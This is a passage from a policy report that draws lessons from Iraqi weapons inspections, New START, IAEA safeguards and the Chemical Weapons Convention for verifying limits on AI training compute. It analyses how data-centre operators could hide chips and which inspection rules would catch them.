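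A photograph of servers on a truck would also prove less than the photographs from Iraq did. Coils, pole pieces and vacuum chambers together pointed to calutrons, which Iraq said it did not have. A server being moved looks like any other server, and the operator may be entitled to own it. The IAEA had the same difficulty with the ordinary electrical equipment it found in Iraqi warehouses and trucks, much of which could have served a calutron plant, though no single item proved anything. A photograph of servers would be strong evidence only if the serial numbers were legible or if moving the servers was itself a violation.

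A registry of serial numbers gives chip inspectors an inventory to check against. Kay's team had none, because Iraq had not declared the magnets. If the team had not seen the crews at work at Abu Ghraib, it would have found a half-empty barracks and learned very little. With a registry, 5,000 missing chips would count against the operator even if nobody saw them leave. The registry would also help against the trick of 1 and 2 July, because an operator who showed inspectors other servers would have to copy the identifiers too, though that is far easier than making a convincing copy of a 40-ton magnet.

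Accelerators that were never in the registry would be as undeclared as the magnets, without the bulk that gave the magnets away.

Power and cooling are a more reliable clue to where accelerators run than to where they are hidden, because chips in a warehouse need no power. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s implies about 5 megawatts for the 5,000 implicated chips, not far below the power connection that looked so odd at Tuwaitha. If all 5,000 were at one site of 10,000 chips, unplugging them would roughly halve the site's demand, and a meter would record when it happened. The operator could blame maintenance or use the spare power for something else, so the meter reading would be a reason to visit but not proof that chips had been hidden. Hiding the chips for a week would also mean losing a week of their computing, which the operator may accept.

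Iraq's magnets were also hard to get rid of, and most were still in the desert when Iraq gave in. An operator could destroy 5,000 chips and their logs much more easily, and the inspector might then never learn what the chips had computed.

The political conditions of 1991 would be hard to repeat. Kay told the Los Angeles Times that the United States was giving raw intelligence to people without security clearances, and Iraq's deputy prime minister later called him a CIA agent. A government that had voluntarily joined an AI agreement could make a similar accusation against inspectors who acted on a rival's tips, and those inspectors would not have a recent military victory behind them if guards refused to let them in.

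The view from the water tower would be easier to replace at a data centre. Inspectors can post someone at every exit before they announce themselves at the front, and an agreement could require permanent cameras over the loading docks, where satellites cannot see. Because soldiers at Fallujah tried to seize the inspectors' cameras, these cameras should send their images off-site as they record them.

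## Iraq, 1991 to 1998: organised concealment and inspections without notice

Two days after inspectors photographed the convoy at Fallujah, Iraq formed a committee to decide what to do with the weapons and equipment it was still hiding. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation* (Butler, 1998), a briefing to the Security Council by the then head of UNSCOM, dates the committee to 30 June 1991 and names Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, as its chairman. Iraq said the committee decided to declare the nuclear programme. Butler understood that it also decided to destroy many of the other banned weapons in secret. Inspectors spent the next seven years trying to find out what Iraq had destroyed and what it had kept.

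### Weapons destroyed without a record

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to destroy its weapons under UN supervision, but it declared only some of them. According to Butler, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85. It declared 38,000 chemical munitions, including empty ones, and kept 46,000. It declared no biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted to part of the concealment and said it had destroyed the undeclared weapons the previous summer. Iraq later told the Security Council that the destruction had gone "entirely unrecorded", because nobody had expected to have to prove it.

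Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the remains in the desert. They melted down some components and threw others into rivers and canals. They also used the destruction as cover for keeping some items. In July 1991 a major in the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected the regime, hid diverted missile-making equipment at his villa in a Baghdad suburb. The Guard moved it elsewhere in March 1992.

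UNSCOM tried to check Iraq's account by weight. Iraq said it had sent ten lorryloads of missile components to the Tikrit area and blown up nine of them in a dry riverbed called Al Alam. That should have left about 100 tonnes of debris, but inspectors could account for only 12. Iraq then said its crews had dug up some of the parts in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the estimated 200 tonnes of ingots from this and other meltings, but could verify only 50. Iraq replied that some of the material had gone into rivers. UNSCOM also found that more than 100 vehicles, not ten, had gathered at Al Alam in the first week of July 1991 and had left before any destruction began.

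Other discrepancies concerned dates. For years Iraq said that it had destroyed some missile launchers at a particular site in July 1991. When aerial photographs showed no activity there then, it changed the date to October. Butler wanted to know why Iraq would lie about the date, but he gave no answer in his briefing.

### From checking declarations to investigating concealment

Until 1995 UNSCOM mainly compared what Iraq declared with what inspectors could find. That August Hussein Kamel, who was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and led inspectors to 150 boxes of documents at Kamel's chicken farm. Iraq said Kamel had hidden them on his own initiative.

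UNSCOM doubted this, partly because a photograph from 26 July showed about ten shipping containers at the farm. On 9 August, the day after Kamel left the country, the containers were gone and lorries were arriving and leaving. Inspectors arrived on 20 August. Iraq said the containers were for the potato harvest, but no such containers appeared in photographs from other years. Butler suspected that security officers had spent the days in between sorting the papers they would hand over from those they would keep, though he conceded that he had no strong evidence.

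UNSCOM (1997) reports that from the spring of 1996 its inspections targeted the "concealment mechanism" as well as weapons. The idea was that if Iraq was moving things, somebody had to be giving orders, providing lorries and guarding the hiding places, and inspectors might find those people more easily than the weapons. After resigning in 1998, Scott Ritter, an American inspector who led much of this work, named four bodies involved in the concealment: the Special Republican Guard, the Intelligence Service, the General Security Directorate and Special Security. According to a Washington Institute summary of his views, Saddam's own secretariat directed them. Butler added that convoys under Special Security's control could pass checkpoints without papers, which would explain why inspectors found no records of the traffic at Al Alam.

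In March 1997 a special team inspected 17 sites, most of them belonging to the Special Republican Guard or to the intelligence and security services, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). UNMOVIC was the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

The inquiry was difficult because the guards at these sites had reason to keep inspectors out whether or not there was a missile inside. Their job was to protect Saddam, and the government that had just fought a war against him was supplying many of the inspectors.

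### Three inspections in 1996

The first took place on 8 March. A 43-member team looking for missile documents arrived without notice at a building of the Ministry of Irrigation in central Baghdad, and the Iraqis refused to let it in. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), an account by a former UNSCOM inspector, says that the team camped outside and photographed everyone who entered or left. After 18 hours, Iraq let part of the team search the building. They found a burning incinerator, which Iraq's UN ambassador explained by saying that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out."

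According to a Washington Institute chronology, the inspectors reported that all important documents had been removed. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, was more cautious, saying that Iraq had probably destroyed any incriminating documents, if there had been any. The photographs could show people carrying boxes out but not what was burning inside.

Three days later the same team went to an underground Republican Guard barracks at Sarabadi, about 50 kilometres from Baghdad. An American official said it might hold banned launchers for Scud missiles. The Iraqis kept the inspectors out for 11 hours. Tucker does not report that they found a launcher. A launcher is much harder to burn or carry past a camera than a file, so not finding one is better evidence of innocence than not finding documents.

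In June inspectors went to two military sites south-west of Baghdad at the same time, which should have kept Iraq from clearing one while they were busy at the other. Iraq closed the gates at both sites at 2 p.m. on 13 June. That day UNSCOM told Iraq which areas its helicopter would fly over the next morning, and Iraq raised no objection. The helicopter took off at 8.02 a.m. to support the teams on the ground. At 8.33, when the gates had been shut for more than 18 hours, an Iraqi pilot on board refused to let it fly over the first site, according to the chief inspector's report in UNSCOM (1996).

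Iraq declared five Republican Guard bases off limits that week, and Tucker writes that Iraqi troops aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. The dispute ended on 22 June, when Iraq promised "unconditional, unrestricted and immediate access to all sites", as Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access* reported. In return, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns, which Iraq could cite in later disputes over access.

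In the worked example above, staff needed 15 hours and 38 minutes to remove every implicated server from a site. They could not have finished in the 11 hours at Sarabadi, but they could have in the 18 hours at the ministry, even though the inspectors arrived there without notice.

### How Iraq learned where inspectors were going

Iraqi intelligence officers bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and listened in on their radios. They also placed agents in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. When UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, met Hussein Kamel in Jordan in 1995, Kamel recognised Ekéus's interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to talk in front of him. Tucker takes this story from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

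Iraq got some of its warning from the rules. Inspectors could reach distant sites only by helicopter, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not fire. UNSCOM tried to hide its destination by naming a large block of airspace instead of a site. Tucker notes that this still gave useful clues to officials worried about a particular place inside the block.

That weakness would apply to chips as well. Suppose the operator in the worked example keeps all 5,000 implicated chips at one of its ten sites and learns that inspectors will visit one of the ten tomorrow. It knows which site it has to clear, even if it doesn't know which one they will visit. Keeping the destination secret still disrupts the operator's work, because it must shut down part of that site every time a visit is possible, but the operator still has a day to clear the site.

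UNSCOM took several precautions:

- It named most sites only when the team reached them, and teams took roundabout routes so that their Iraqi escorts could not guess the target.
- Inspectors used call signs on the radio instead of names, kept plans in secure rooms and restricted who could read reports.
- On arrival, they told staff not to leave until the search was over, while helicopters hovered over the perimeter to watch for anything going out.

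The secrecy sometimes hindered the inspectors. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes teams from different weapons groups accidentally turning up at the same site, and one team discovering that colleagues regularly inspected a site it had thought was new.

Tucker thought that leaks helped explain why surprise inspections had found so little since 1992. Inspectors would arrive at a suspect building and find it emptied, apparently because Iraq expected them. Iraq was certainly spying on the inspectors, but an empty building looks much the same whether it was cleared the night before or never held anything.

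After a confrontation over presidential palaces, Iraq and the UN secretary-general signed an agreement in February 1998 that opened eight "presidential sites" under special procedures, with senior diplomats accompanying the inspectors. The first visits began about a month later, the longest notice Iraq received. Inspectors sampled soil, air and water, wiped surfaces for traces of chemical and biological agents, and searched for hidden rooms with ground-penetrating radar. Finding nothing after a month's notice could rule out a buried production hall, but it was very weak evidence that the sites had never held documents or other items small enough to remove by car.

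### Tags and cameras

Alongside the surprise visits, UNSCOM routinely tracked equipment that Iraq was allowed to own. The ceasefire terms permitted missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and many factories had machines that could make either legal or banned products. Inspectors tagged missile hardware so they could identify it on later visits. From 1996 they also checked imported "dual-use" equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, when it entered the country and again after a factory had installed it. Suppliers reported their sales separately, so UNSCOM could compare those reports with its inspectors' findings.

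A tag can show that an item is the same one as before, but not what has happened to it between visits, so UNSCOM also used cameras. Its staff in Baghdad could watch dozens of factories by closed-circuit television. UNMOVIC reports that sunlight blinded the cameras, dust covered their lenses, heat interrupted the signal and power cuts left rooms dark. When a camera pointed at a specific machine, Iraq often stopped using that machine. Cameras watching vehicles at the gate gave some idea of what was going on at a site. Other cameras helped to show whether Iraq was preparing for an inspection, and recorded it moving equipment out when it expected an air strike.

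That strengthens the case for putting cameras over a data centre's loading docks. An operator can run prohibited training on servers that no camera covers, but it has to take servers through a door to remove them.

UNSCOM also had problems because it counted weapons without identifying them. In September 1991 it supervised the destruction of many empty bombs at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, and recorded only the number of each type, not their markings. Four years later Iraq admitted that it had built biological weapons, and that some of those bombs had been meant for them. UNSCOM had to ask for Iraq's own video of the bombs to work out how many of the ones it had destroyed were meant for biological weapons.

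The monitoring seems to have worked. UNMOVIC says that Iraq dropped several hidden missile projects once the system was running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. However, Butler's briefing describes secret work on missile gyroscopes in 1993 and 1994 that used staff and facilities UNSCOM was already monitoring.

### Iraq's objections to the concealment inquiry

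Iraq put its case to members of the Security Council the day before Butler's briefing. In *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) first complained about when UNSCOM had created its concealment section. They said that Iraq had handed over Kamel's documents in August 1995 and ordered its officials to cooperate, and that UNSCOM had responded by creating the section in June 1996.

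Their second complaint was that the section had found nothing. They said it had claimed that Iraq was hiding up to 25 operational missiles, one or two launchers and two nuclear devices without their cores. Inspectors had searched military bases, farms, a church and a monastery because of such claims. The delegation considered the theory disproved because the searches had failed and UNSCOM's own accounting for missile engines, launchers and special warheads now balanced.

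Third, UNSCOM set no end point for the inquiry. It kept searching for documents it believed Iraq still had, and it would not commit to a finite list of questions whose answers would close the case. While the inquiry continued, 22 million people were living under sanctions.

Iraq also objected to the inspectors themselves. In a letter, the Government of Iraq (1997) called the conduct of American inspectors a threat to its national security. UNMOVIC later acknowledged a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence, because governments supplied and paid most of its staff.

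Iraq had given the inspectors good reason to mistrust it. It had hidden an entire biological weapons programme for four years and was still changing its account in 1998. When fragments of special warheads turned up in 1997 at a site where Iraq had declared none, it said that a farmer had found them, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. It dropped this explanation in February 1998, four months before telling the Council that the remaining suspicions were unjustified. Its demand for a finite list was still reasonable, because an inspected party that cannot learn what would satisfy the inspectors has little reason to cooperate.

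Iraq ended cooperation on 31 October 1998, and UNSCOM's inspectors left for good in December.

### Most of the weapons were already gone

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country with no guards to stop it. Its final report in 2004 concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found a small number of old chemical munitions, but no stockpile. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had probably kept no Scud-type missiles.

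So the central claim in Iraq's account was broadly true, even though Iraq had lied about many of the details. UNMOVIC came to think that most of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate, with some exceptions. For example, Iraqi scientists did not reveal where they had really destroyed one batch of biological agent until 2004.

This result may mean that the inspections worked far better than people believed. Iraq began destroying its hidden weapons within weeks of being caught at Fallujah, and Kamel and other senior Iraqis told inspectors that the UN's presence had deterred them from starting again. UNMOVIC draws this conclusion in its list of lessons, though it was judging its own work and that of its predecessor. Sanctions and the threat of bombing must also have played a part.

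The other reading is that inspectors and governments took evasive behaviour as proof of hidden stocks. Ritter's claims in 1998 show how this could happen. He said that Iraq had between five and twelve missiles in dispersed hiding places, and every component of three nuclear bombs except the nuclear material. He also said that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so even a short delay could make an inspection useless. No inspection could count against these claims, because even a failure to find missiles could be taken as proof that Iraq had moved them in time.

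Both readings are right, but about different years. The surprise inspection at Fallujah and the later monitoring probably did a great deal to disarm Iraq. By 1996, however, the standoffs at the gates showed little except that Iraq didn't want inspectors inside. Besides hiding weapons, Iraq may have wanted to protect Saddam, keep documents or cover up earlier lies. After four years of deception, inspectors understandably suspected the worst, but Iraq's dishonesty didn't show how many missiles it had left.

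### Judging unexplained movements of chips

The same mistake would be easy to make with accelerators. Suppose an operator hiding a violation would refuse entry to a sensitive building nine times out of ten, and an innocent but secretive operator would refuse six times out of ten. On these invented figures, the guilty operator is only 1.5 times as likely to refuse, so an inspector who began with even odds should raise the estimated chance of a violation only from 50 to 60 per cent after a refusal.

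Ten refusals may be hardly more evidence of concealment than one, because an operator that turns inspectors away from one building to protect its customers' secrets will turn them away from the next for the same reason. If each refusal were independent evidence, ten would raise the probability of concealment to 98 per cent. Lorries leaving a data centre at night are similarly ambiguous. The operator may be hiding a training run, or it may be selling old servers and prefer that its competitors not know.

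If an unannounced transfer of chips is itself a violation, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an inspector can demand to see the chips without first accusing the operator of a prohibited run. Such a rule would need its own penalty. UNMOVIC suggests that specific penalties in the ceasefire resolution might have stopped Iraq from destroying its weapons in secret.

An innocent operator would also have a much better defence than Iraq did. Iraq could not produce weapons that it had blown up, and UNMOVIC calls proving such a negative "mission impossible" in many cases. Missing chips still exist unless someone has destroyed them, and they still hold their logs. The operator can clear itself by producing them, provided that the inspector can tell they are the same chips. If the operator has shredded them without a witness, the inspector has to weigh scrap, as inspectors did in the riverbed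 at Al Alam. Inspectors should therefore record each chip's identity and read its log before anyone destroys it.

Finally, the parties could agree in advance on how much uncertainty to tolerate. One undiscovered warhead could kill thousands of people, so UNSCOM had reason to investigate small discrepancies. But a large training run needs thousands of chips. If 5,000 go missing and the operator returns 4,900 with clean logs, the other 100 are too few to have done such a run by themselves. The inspector can fine the operator for losing them and close the case, unless the inspector has reason to reopen it because of chips elsewhere.

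## Missile and nuclear-material treaties: tags, movement freezes and simultaneous inspections

Unlike Iraq, which accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their missile inspections as equals, and each expected both to inspect and to be inspected. They therefore agreed in advance what the inspected side had to stop moving, when it had to stop, and how long it could keep inspectors waiting.

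*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest systems for tracking missiles and nuclear material. This is limited evidence that they work, because Baker knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat them, and a successful attempt might never be discovered. Earlier nuclear inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities. All these systems work best on items that a state has declared, and the same would be true of a chip registry.

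### Missile numbers and reports of each move

START I, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 December 2009 after 15 years in force. The two sides signed its replacement, New START, the following April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. START I required unique identifiers only on mobile land-based missiles, and New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber.

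New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* (2010) requires each side to mark its own missiles with numbers, using its own technology, and forbids changing a number. Each number goes on the missile's first stage and again on its canister or container, so inspectors can read it without opening anything.

Both treaties also required each side to report changes in its declared data within five days and to send a full update every six months. New START required Russia to give 48 hours' warning before missiles left its Votkinsk plant, which gave the United States time to observe them by satellite, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

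These measures mainly prevent double-counting. If a missile appears at two bases, its number appears twice, and the reports should explain how it got there. The measures are much weaker against substitution, because they don't stop a state from painting the same number on two missiles. The state would then have to keep both from being seen at the same time, which is hard with missiles but easy with chips. A false number also does more damage in chip inspections, because inspectors need to know what a particular chip has been doing, whereas missile inspectors care mostly about how many missiles there are.

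Baker argues that compulsory reports are useful even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Checking an operator's repair claims against the manufacturer's records of returns, as suggested above, works the same way.

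The main drawback for the reporting side is the loss of secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which Baker takes as a sign that governments could bear to disclose the locations of data centres. Reporting repairs would be little trouble, since an operator with 100,000 chips would send away about nine a week at the replacement rate in the worked example above. A five-day deadline for reports is too long, though, because an operator could move racks out on Monday and have them back on Friday before any report was due. Satellites that might spot a missile making that trip would not spot a server. A chip agreement would need notice before each move, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires.

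START I also provided for inspections after mobile missiles left their bases together for exercises. Inspectors could choose up to 40 per cent of the bases involved at random, with at least one for each type of missile that had taken part, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New START dropped this inspection. This kind of inspection would be useful when a data-centre operator replaces a generation of hardware, because thousands of legitimate moves could hide a few illegitimate ones. Inspectors could wait until the work was finished and then check four out of ten sites.

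### One New START inspection, hour by hour

Suppose American inspectors want to count the warheads on a missile at a Russian silo base. Counting from the moment their aircraft lands, the longest permitted timetable is as follows:

- **32 hours before landing:** The United States announces that a team is coming and where it will enter the country, but not which base it will inspect. Each point of entry serves particular bases, so Russia can already rule some out.
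- **Hour 0:** The team lands, and Russian escorts examine its equipment, which may include two 30-metre measuring tapes, ten torches and 100 tamper-proof seals.
- **Hour 4:** The team leader must by now have named the base and the type of inspection in writing.
- **Hour 5:** Russia must have stopped all restricted movements at the base.
- **Hour 28:** Russia must have brought the team to the base.

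The inspectors choose which missile to see after a briefing at the base. Russia therefore learns which base they will inspect only after they have landed, and which missile only after they have reached the base.

Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the freeze also bars the host from removing any container, closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold a missile. The host may not open silo doors that were closed when the freeze began, or start work on removing missiles or changing their warheads. Once the inspectors have chosen a missile, the restrictions end for the others but continue for that one until the inspectors reach it.

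At the silo, the inspectors check its coordinates with a satellite receiver to confirm it is the one they chose. They watch the opening from within 50 metres, or from farther away if they need to for a clear view. If a vehicle enters or leaves the area while the crew is preparing the missile, the escorts must show that it is not carrying warheads. If the crew takes the front of the missile elsewhere for viewing, the inspectors may keep it in sight the whole way.

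These rules close the gap between choosing an object and examining it, which is when substitution and relocation happen. A chip inspector could follow almost the same rules by choosing the serial numbers on arrival, walking to each server, and keeping each chip in sight from the rack to the table where someone reads its log.

### When a freeze on servers would have to start

New START allows up to an hour between naming the base to be inspected and freezing movement there. That matters little for a missile in a silo, because removing one takes heavy equipment, but staff in the worked example can remove 40 servers, or 320 chips, in an hour. If a site of 10,000 chips holds 500 implicated ones, removing 320 of them leaves 180, and the chance that a random sample of 60 chips from the floor will expose the run falls from 95 to 68 per cent.

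The 36 hours before the base is named are a bigger problem. An operator with 500 implicated chips at each of its ten sites could remove them all in about 95 minutes if it had crews at every site, without needing to know which site the inspectors had chosen. Inspectors who drew serial numbers from the registry would find that chips were missing, but the operator would have had a day and a half to prepare substitutes. A freeze on chips should therefore start at every site with the first announcement, or the inspectors should announce nothing until they arrive.

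The freeze would also have to cover arrivals. New START restricts what leaves the base, which is sensible when the worry is a missile escaping the count. But an operator that has emptied some racks needs to bring in other chips to fill them, and a ban on removals alone would allow that.

A movement freeze would not disrupt a data centre much. Suppose all ten sites are frozen for 60 hours, from the first announcement to the inspectors' arrival. At nine replacements a week, about three faulty chips would be due to leave during the freeze, and they could wait in a storeroom. Customers' jobs could keep running because the freeze applies only to hardware. The freeze would disrupt construction most, since a delayed delivery might leave installation crews idle.

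New START exempts work needed to resolve an emergency involving a missile, launcher, submarine or bomber. Data centres would need a similar exemption for fires and coolant leaks, and an operator could abuse it. One remedy would be to let staff move endangered servers only to a designated room on the same site, where inspectors could later examine them.

### How New START ended

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments extended it for five more in 2021. Russia announced in early 2023 that it was suspending participation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both sides had already paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they never restarted them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia also withheld the data due on 1 March 2023 and its notifications of missile movements.

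The treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China announced a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on a successor are under way.

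New START went almost six of its 15 years without inspections, despite having an hour-by-hour procedure for them. Inspectors trigger a movement freeze, so it constrains a government only while that government is willing to admit them. The automatic parts of the system were no more durable, since Russia also stopped sending notifications.

### Borrowing between nuclear plants

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants to build weapons. It assumes any country might cheat. In *Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, the IAEA (1985) compares this to airport security, which treats every bag as if it might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger. For each type of plant, its analysts work out how somebody could remove material and hide the loss, and what trace this would leave.

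A country can hide missing nuclear material by moving other material between plants before inspections. Suppose two plants each declare 50 identical drums of uranium, but the first is secretly missing five. Before inspectors visit the first plant, the second lends it five drums, so the inspectors count 50. The drums then go back, and a week later the inspectors count 50 at the second plant as well. They have counted 100 drums, but the two plants hold only 95.

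The IAEA addresses this directly with simultaneous inspections, sending teams to both plants at once, or so close together that there is no time to move the drums. The inspectors learn no more than they would from separate visits. The main drawback is the staff required, though a country often has only a few plants that hold the same kind of material.

If an operator has ten data centres and inspectors visit five at once, the other five can still lend chips to any inspected site that is short. Simultaneous visits rule out borrowing completely only if they include every site that could lend chips, or if the inspectors arrive before borrowed chips can. Sending five inspectors to each of the ten sites would require 50 people for a single operator, more than a tenth of the roughly 470 needed for worldwide inspection under the updated version of Shavit's estimate. Other companies and a government's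 own data centres could also lend chips.

A movement freeze could replace some of these visits. If nothing may enter or leave any of the ten sites, one team can visit them in turn over several days, provided people or equipment monitor the doors. Comparing hardware fingerprints between sites, as in the worked example, can also reveal afterward that one site lent accelerators to another.

### Random visits and the mailbox

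Borrowing also depends on knowing when inspectors will come, and the IAEA has usually told its hosts. The standard safeguards agreement, as quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of course slides, requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at some facilities and a week at the rest. But the agreement also allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

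The agency developed short-notice random inspections for plants that make reactor fuel, where material flows through all year. If inspectors come only on scheduled dates, they never see a batch that arrives and leaves between two visits. Under the random scheme, the operator regularly files declarations in a "mailbox", listing what it has received, made and shipped. It files them before it knows whether an inspection will follow, and it cannot later withdraw or change them. It also keeps each item on site for an agreed period. When inspectors arrive, they compare the latest declarations with the material on site.

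This is the most useful of the nuclear methods for a data centre, because it deals with the faulty servers that leave every week. Suppose the operator must hold every faulty chip in a returns room for a week, and inspectors visit in one randomly chosen week out of four on average. An operator shuffling implicated chips out of the building would face two bad options:

- It could send them all at once. A batch of 4,000 has only a one in four chance of meeting a visit, but it equals about nine years of normal replacements, so the declaration itself would bring inspectors to the door.
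- It could add nine implicated chips a week to the nine that normally fail. After ten weeks it would have got rid of only 90, and there would be a 94 per cent chance that inspectors had visited while some were in the room.

This works only if inspectors can still read the log of a broken chip. If they can't, the operator can break chips before an inspection, so the agreement would have to treat an unreadable chip as suspect until someone explained the fault.

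A daily list of every chip and its rack would reveal how fast the operator was growing and perhaps which customers were expanding. To avoid this, the operator could put only a hash of the list in the mailbox each day and keep the list on site. If inspectors came, the operator would show them that day's list, and they could recompute the hash to check that nobody had altered it. On days without a visit, the inspectors would learn nothing about the stock.

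The operator would have to keep escorts available every working day, and inspectors would sometimes arrive at an awkward moment. Nuclear operators face the same problem, and the standard agreement requires the IAEA to take account of the plant's operating programme when it makes unannounced visits. A data-centre operator could likewise name in advance a few weeks a year when a visit would be especially disruptive. The number of weeks should be kept small, because they are also the best weeks for moving chips.

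### Seals, cameras and watched gates

Inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit if they know nobody has touched it since the last one. The IAEA puts nuclear material in tamper-evident containers, or under its own cameras, or both. Baker explains that if the seals are intact and the recordings show no access, the previous count still stands. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. While it lasts, the operator cannot substitute, lend or relocate the sealed items without leaving a trace.

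The IAEA lists a broken seal among the "anomalies" that inspectors must follow up, along with missing material and inconsistent documents, and says that most anomalies have innocent causes. Under New START, for example, inspectors put seals on the weapons bays of some stored bombers. If they later find a damaged seal, they may look inside the bay and then seal it again.

In a data centre, the spares are the obvious thing to seal. As the worked example showed, an operator could pass off 5,000 implicated chips as spares without looking unusual. Spare servers sit idle for long periods, so staff would rarely need to open a sealed cage. Once inspectors have read the logs of the chips inside, an intact seal shows that nobody has used them or swapped them for implicated chips.

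Working servers are harder to seal, because technicians have to open some of the operator's 12,500 servers to replace fans, memory or the accelerators themselves. They would break a seal on a hall door almost every day. With a seal on each server, a repair would break continuity for only eight chips, and inspectors could check that server first on their next visit. The seals would slow each repair slightly but expose no confidential data, because they do not reveal what a server is computing.

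How often inspectors must check seals depends on how quickly a violation could do harm. In 1985 the IAEA aimed to check them at least every four weeks where a plant held highly enriched uranium or plutonium that had not been in a reactor, and every 12 months for natural or low-enriched uranium. It based these intervals on the time needed to turn each material into bomb parts, which for plutonium metal is seven to ten days. The prohibited run in the worked example would take 294 days, so monthly checks would take place several times before it finished. A faster run on more chips would call for more frequent checks.

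Cameras inside the halls would be more intrusive than seals and, as UNSCOM found in Iraq, often fail. Inspectors could watch the gates instead, as they did under the missile treaties. At three missile assembly plants, according to Baker, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors outside the other's fence. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, with notice, and the monitors could measure it, weigh it or, if necessary, X-ray it there. They did not enter the plant, so its owner could keep most of what happened inside secret.

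The Bush administration agreed to end this monitoring at Votkinsk, and Russia refused American requests to restore it under New START. Russia evidently no longer wanted American inspectors living beside its missile plant.

Missile-treaty monitors could ignore most traffic because a long-range missile does not fit in a van, but an accelerator fits in a rucksack. Searching every employee would be costly and unpopular, but it may not be necessary. Removing 5,000 chips, two to a rucksack, would take 2,500 trips, and staff would first have to dismantle 625 servers. Gate monitors could concentrate on anything big enough to carry a whole server and make occasional random bag checks. Most of these monitors would have to be machines, because thirty people at each of ten sites would take up 300 inspectors, nearly two-thirds of the estimated worldwide inspectorate, for one operator.

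### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The methods above work only at sites the inspected side has declared, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites too. Once a member demands one, the convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Members have never used the procedure, but it is worth studying because its negotiators expected the host both to be hiding something and to have legitimate secrets.

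At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the host learns which site they want to inspect. It may then argue that the requested boundary is too wide and propose another. It must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours of their landing, but if the two sides still disagree about the boundary, it can delay their entry until 108 hours after landing, or five days after the minimum notice.

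To make up for this delay, the convention requires the host to start, within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, recording every vehicle that leaves the site in a traffic log, photographs or video. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring. They may film the exits, patrol a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary, and inspect departing vehicles. They may not search people or private cars.

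This is a reasonable compromise for chemical weapons, because a production line is hard to dismantle in a few days and leaves residues. A server leaves no residue and fits in a private car. The table compares how much time the host has under each agreement between learning which site will be inspected and facing any restriction or check on what leaves it. It assumes the minimum notice, the host's full allowance of time after that, and the worked example's rate of 40 servers an hour.

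| Agreement | First restriction or check | Time | Chips staff could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Movement freeze | 1 hour | 320 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, at a site where inspectors are already working | Access to another building | 2 hours | 640 |
| IAEA routine inspection, shortest notice | Inspectors arrive | 24 hours | 7,680 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Host starts recording exits | 24 hours | 7,680 |
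| IAEA routine inspection, longest notice | Inspectors arrive | 1 week | All 10,000 |

The Additional Protocol is a stronger agreement that many countries have added to their IAEA safeguards. Its two-hour notice rule works because the inspectors are already on site.

Only New START's freeze is nearly fast enough for chips, and even that would give an operator with 500 implicated chips at a site time to remove most of them. A data centre's exit log therefore has to be running before the inspection starts, so that inspectors can ask for the previous month's record when they arrive. The log would reveal the operator's pattern of deliveries and collections, which might interest competitors, but nothing about its customers' work.

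The convention has more detailed rules for protecting secrets inside the building. Under "managed access", the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random rather than see them all. Most of these measures would transfer easily to chip inspections. An operator could cover the neighbouring racks and turn off the screens while inspectors walked to the server they had chosen.

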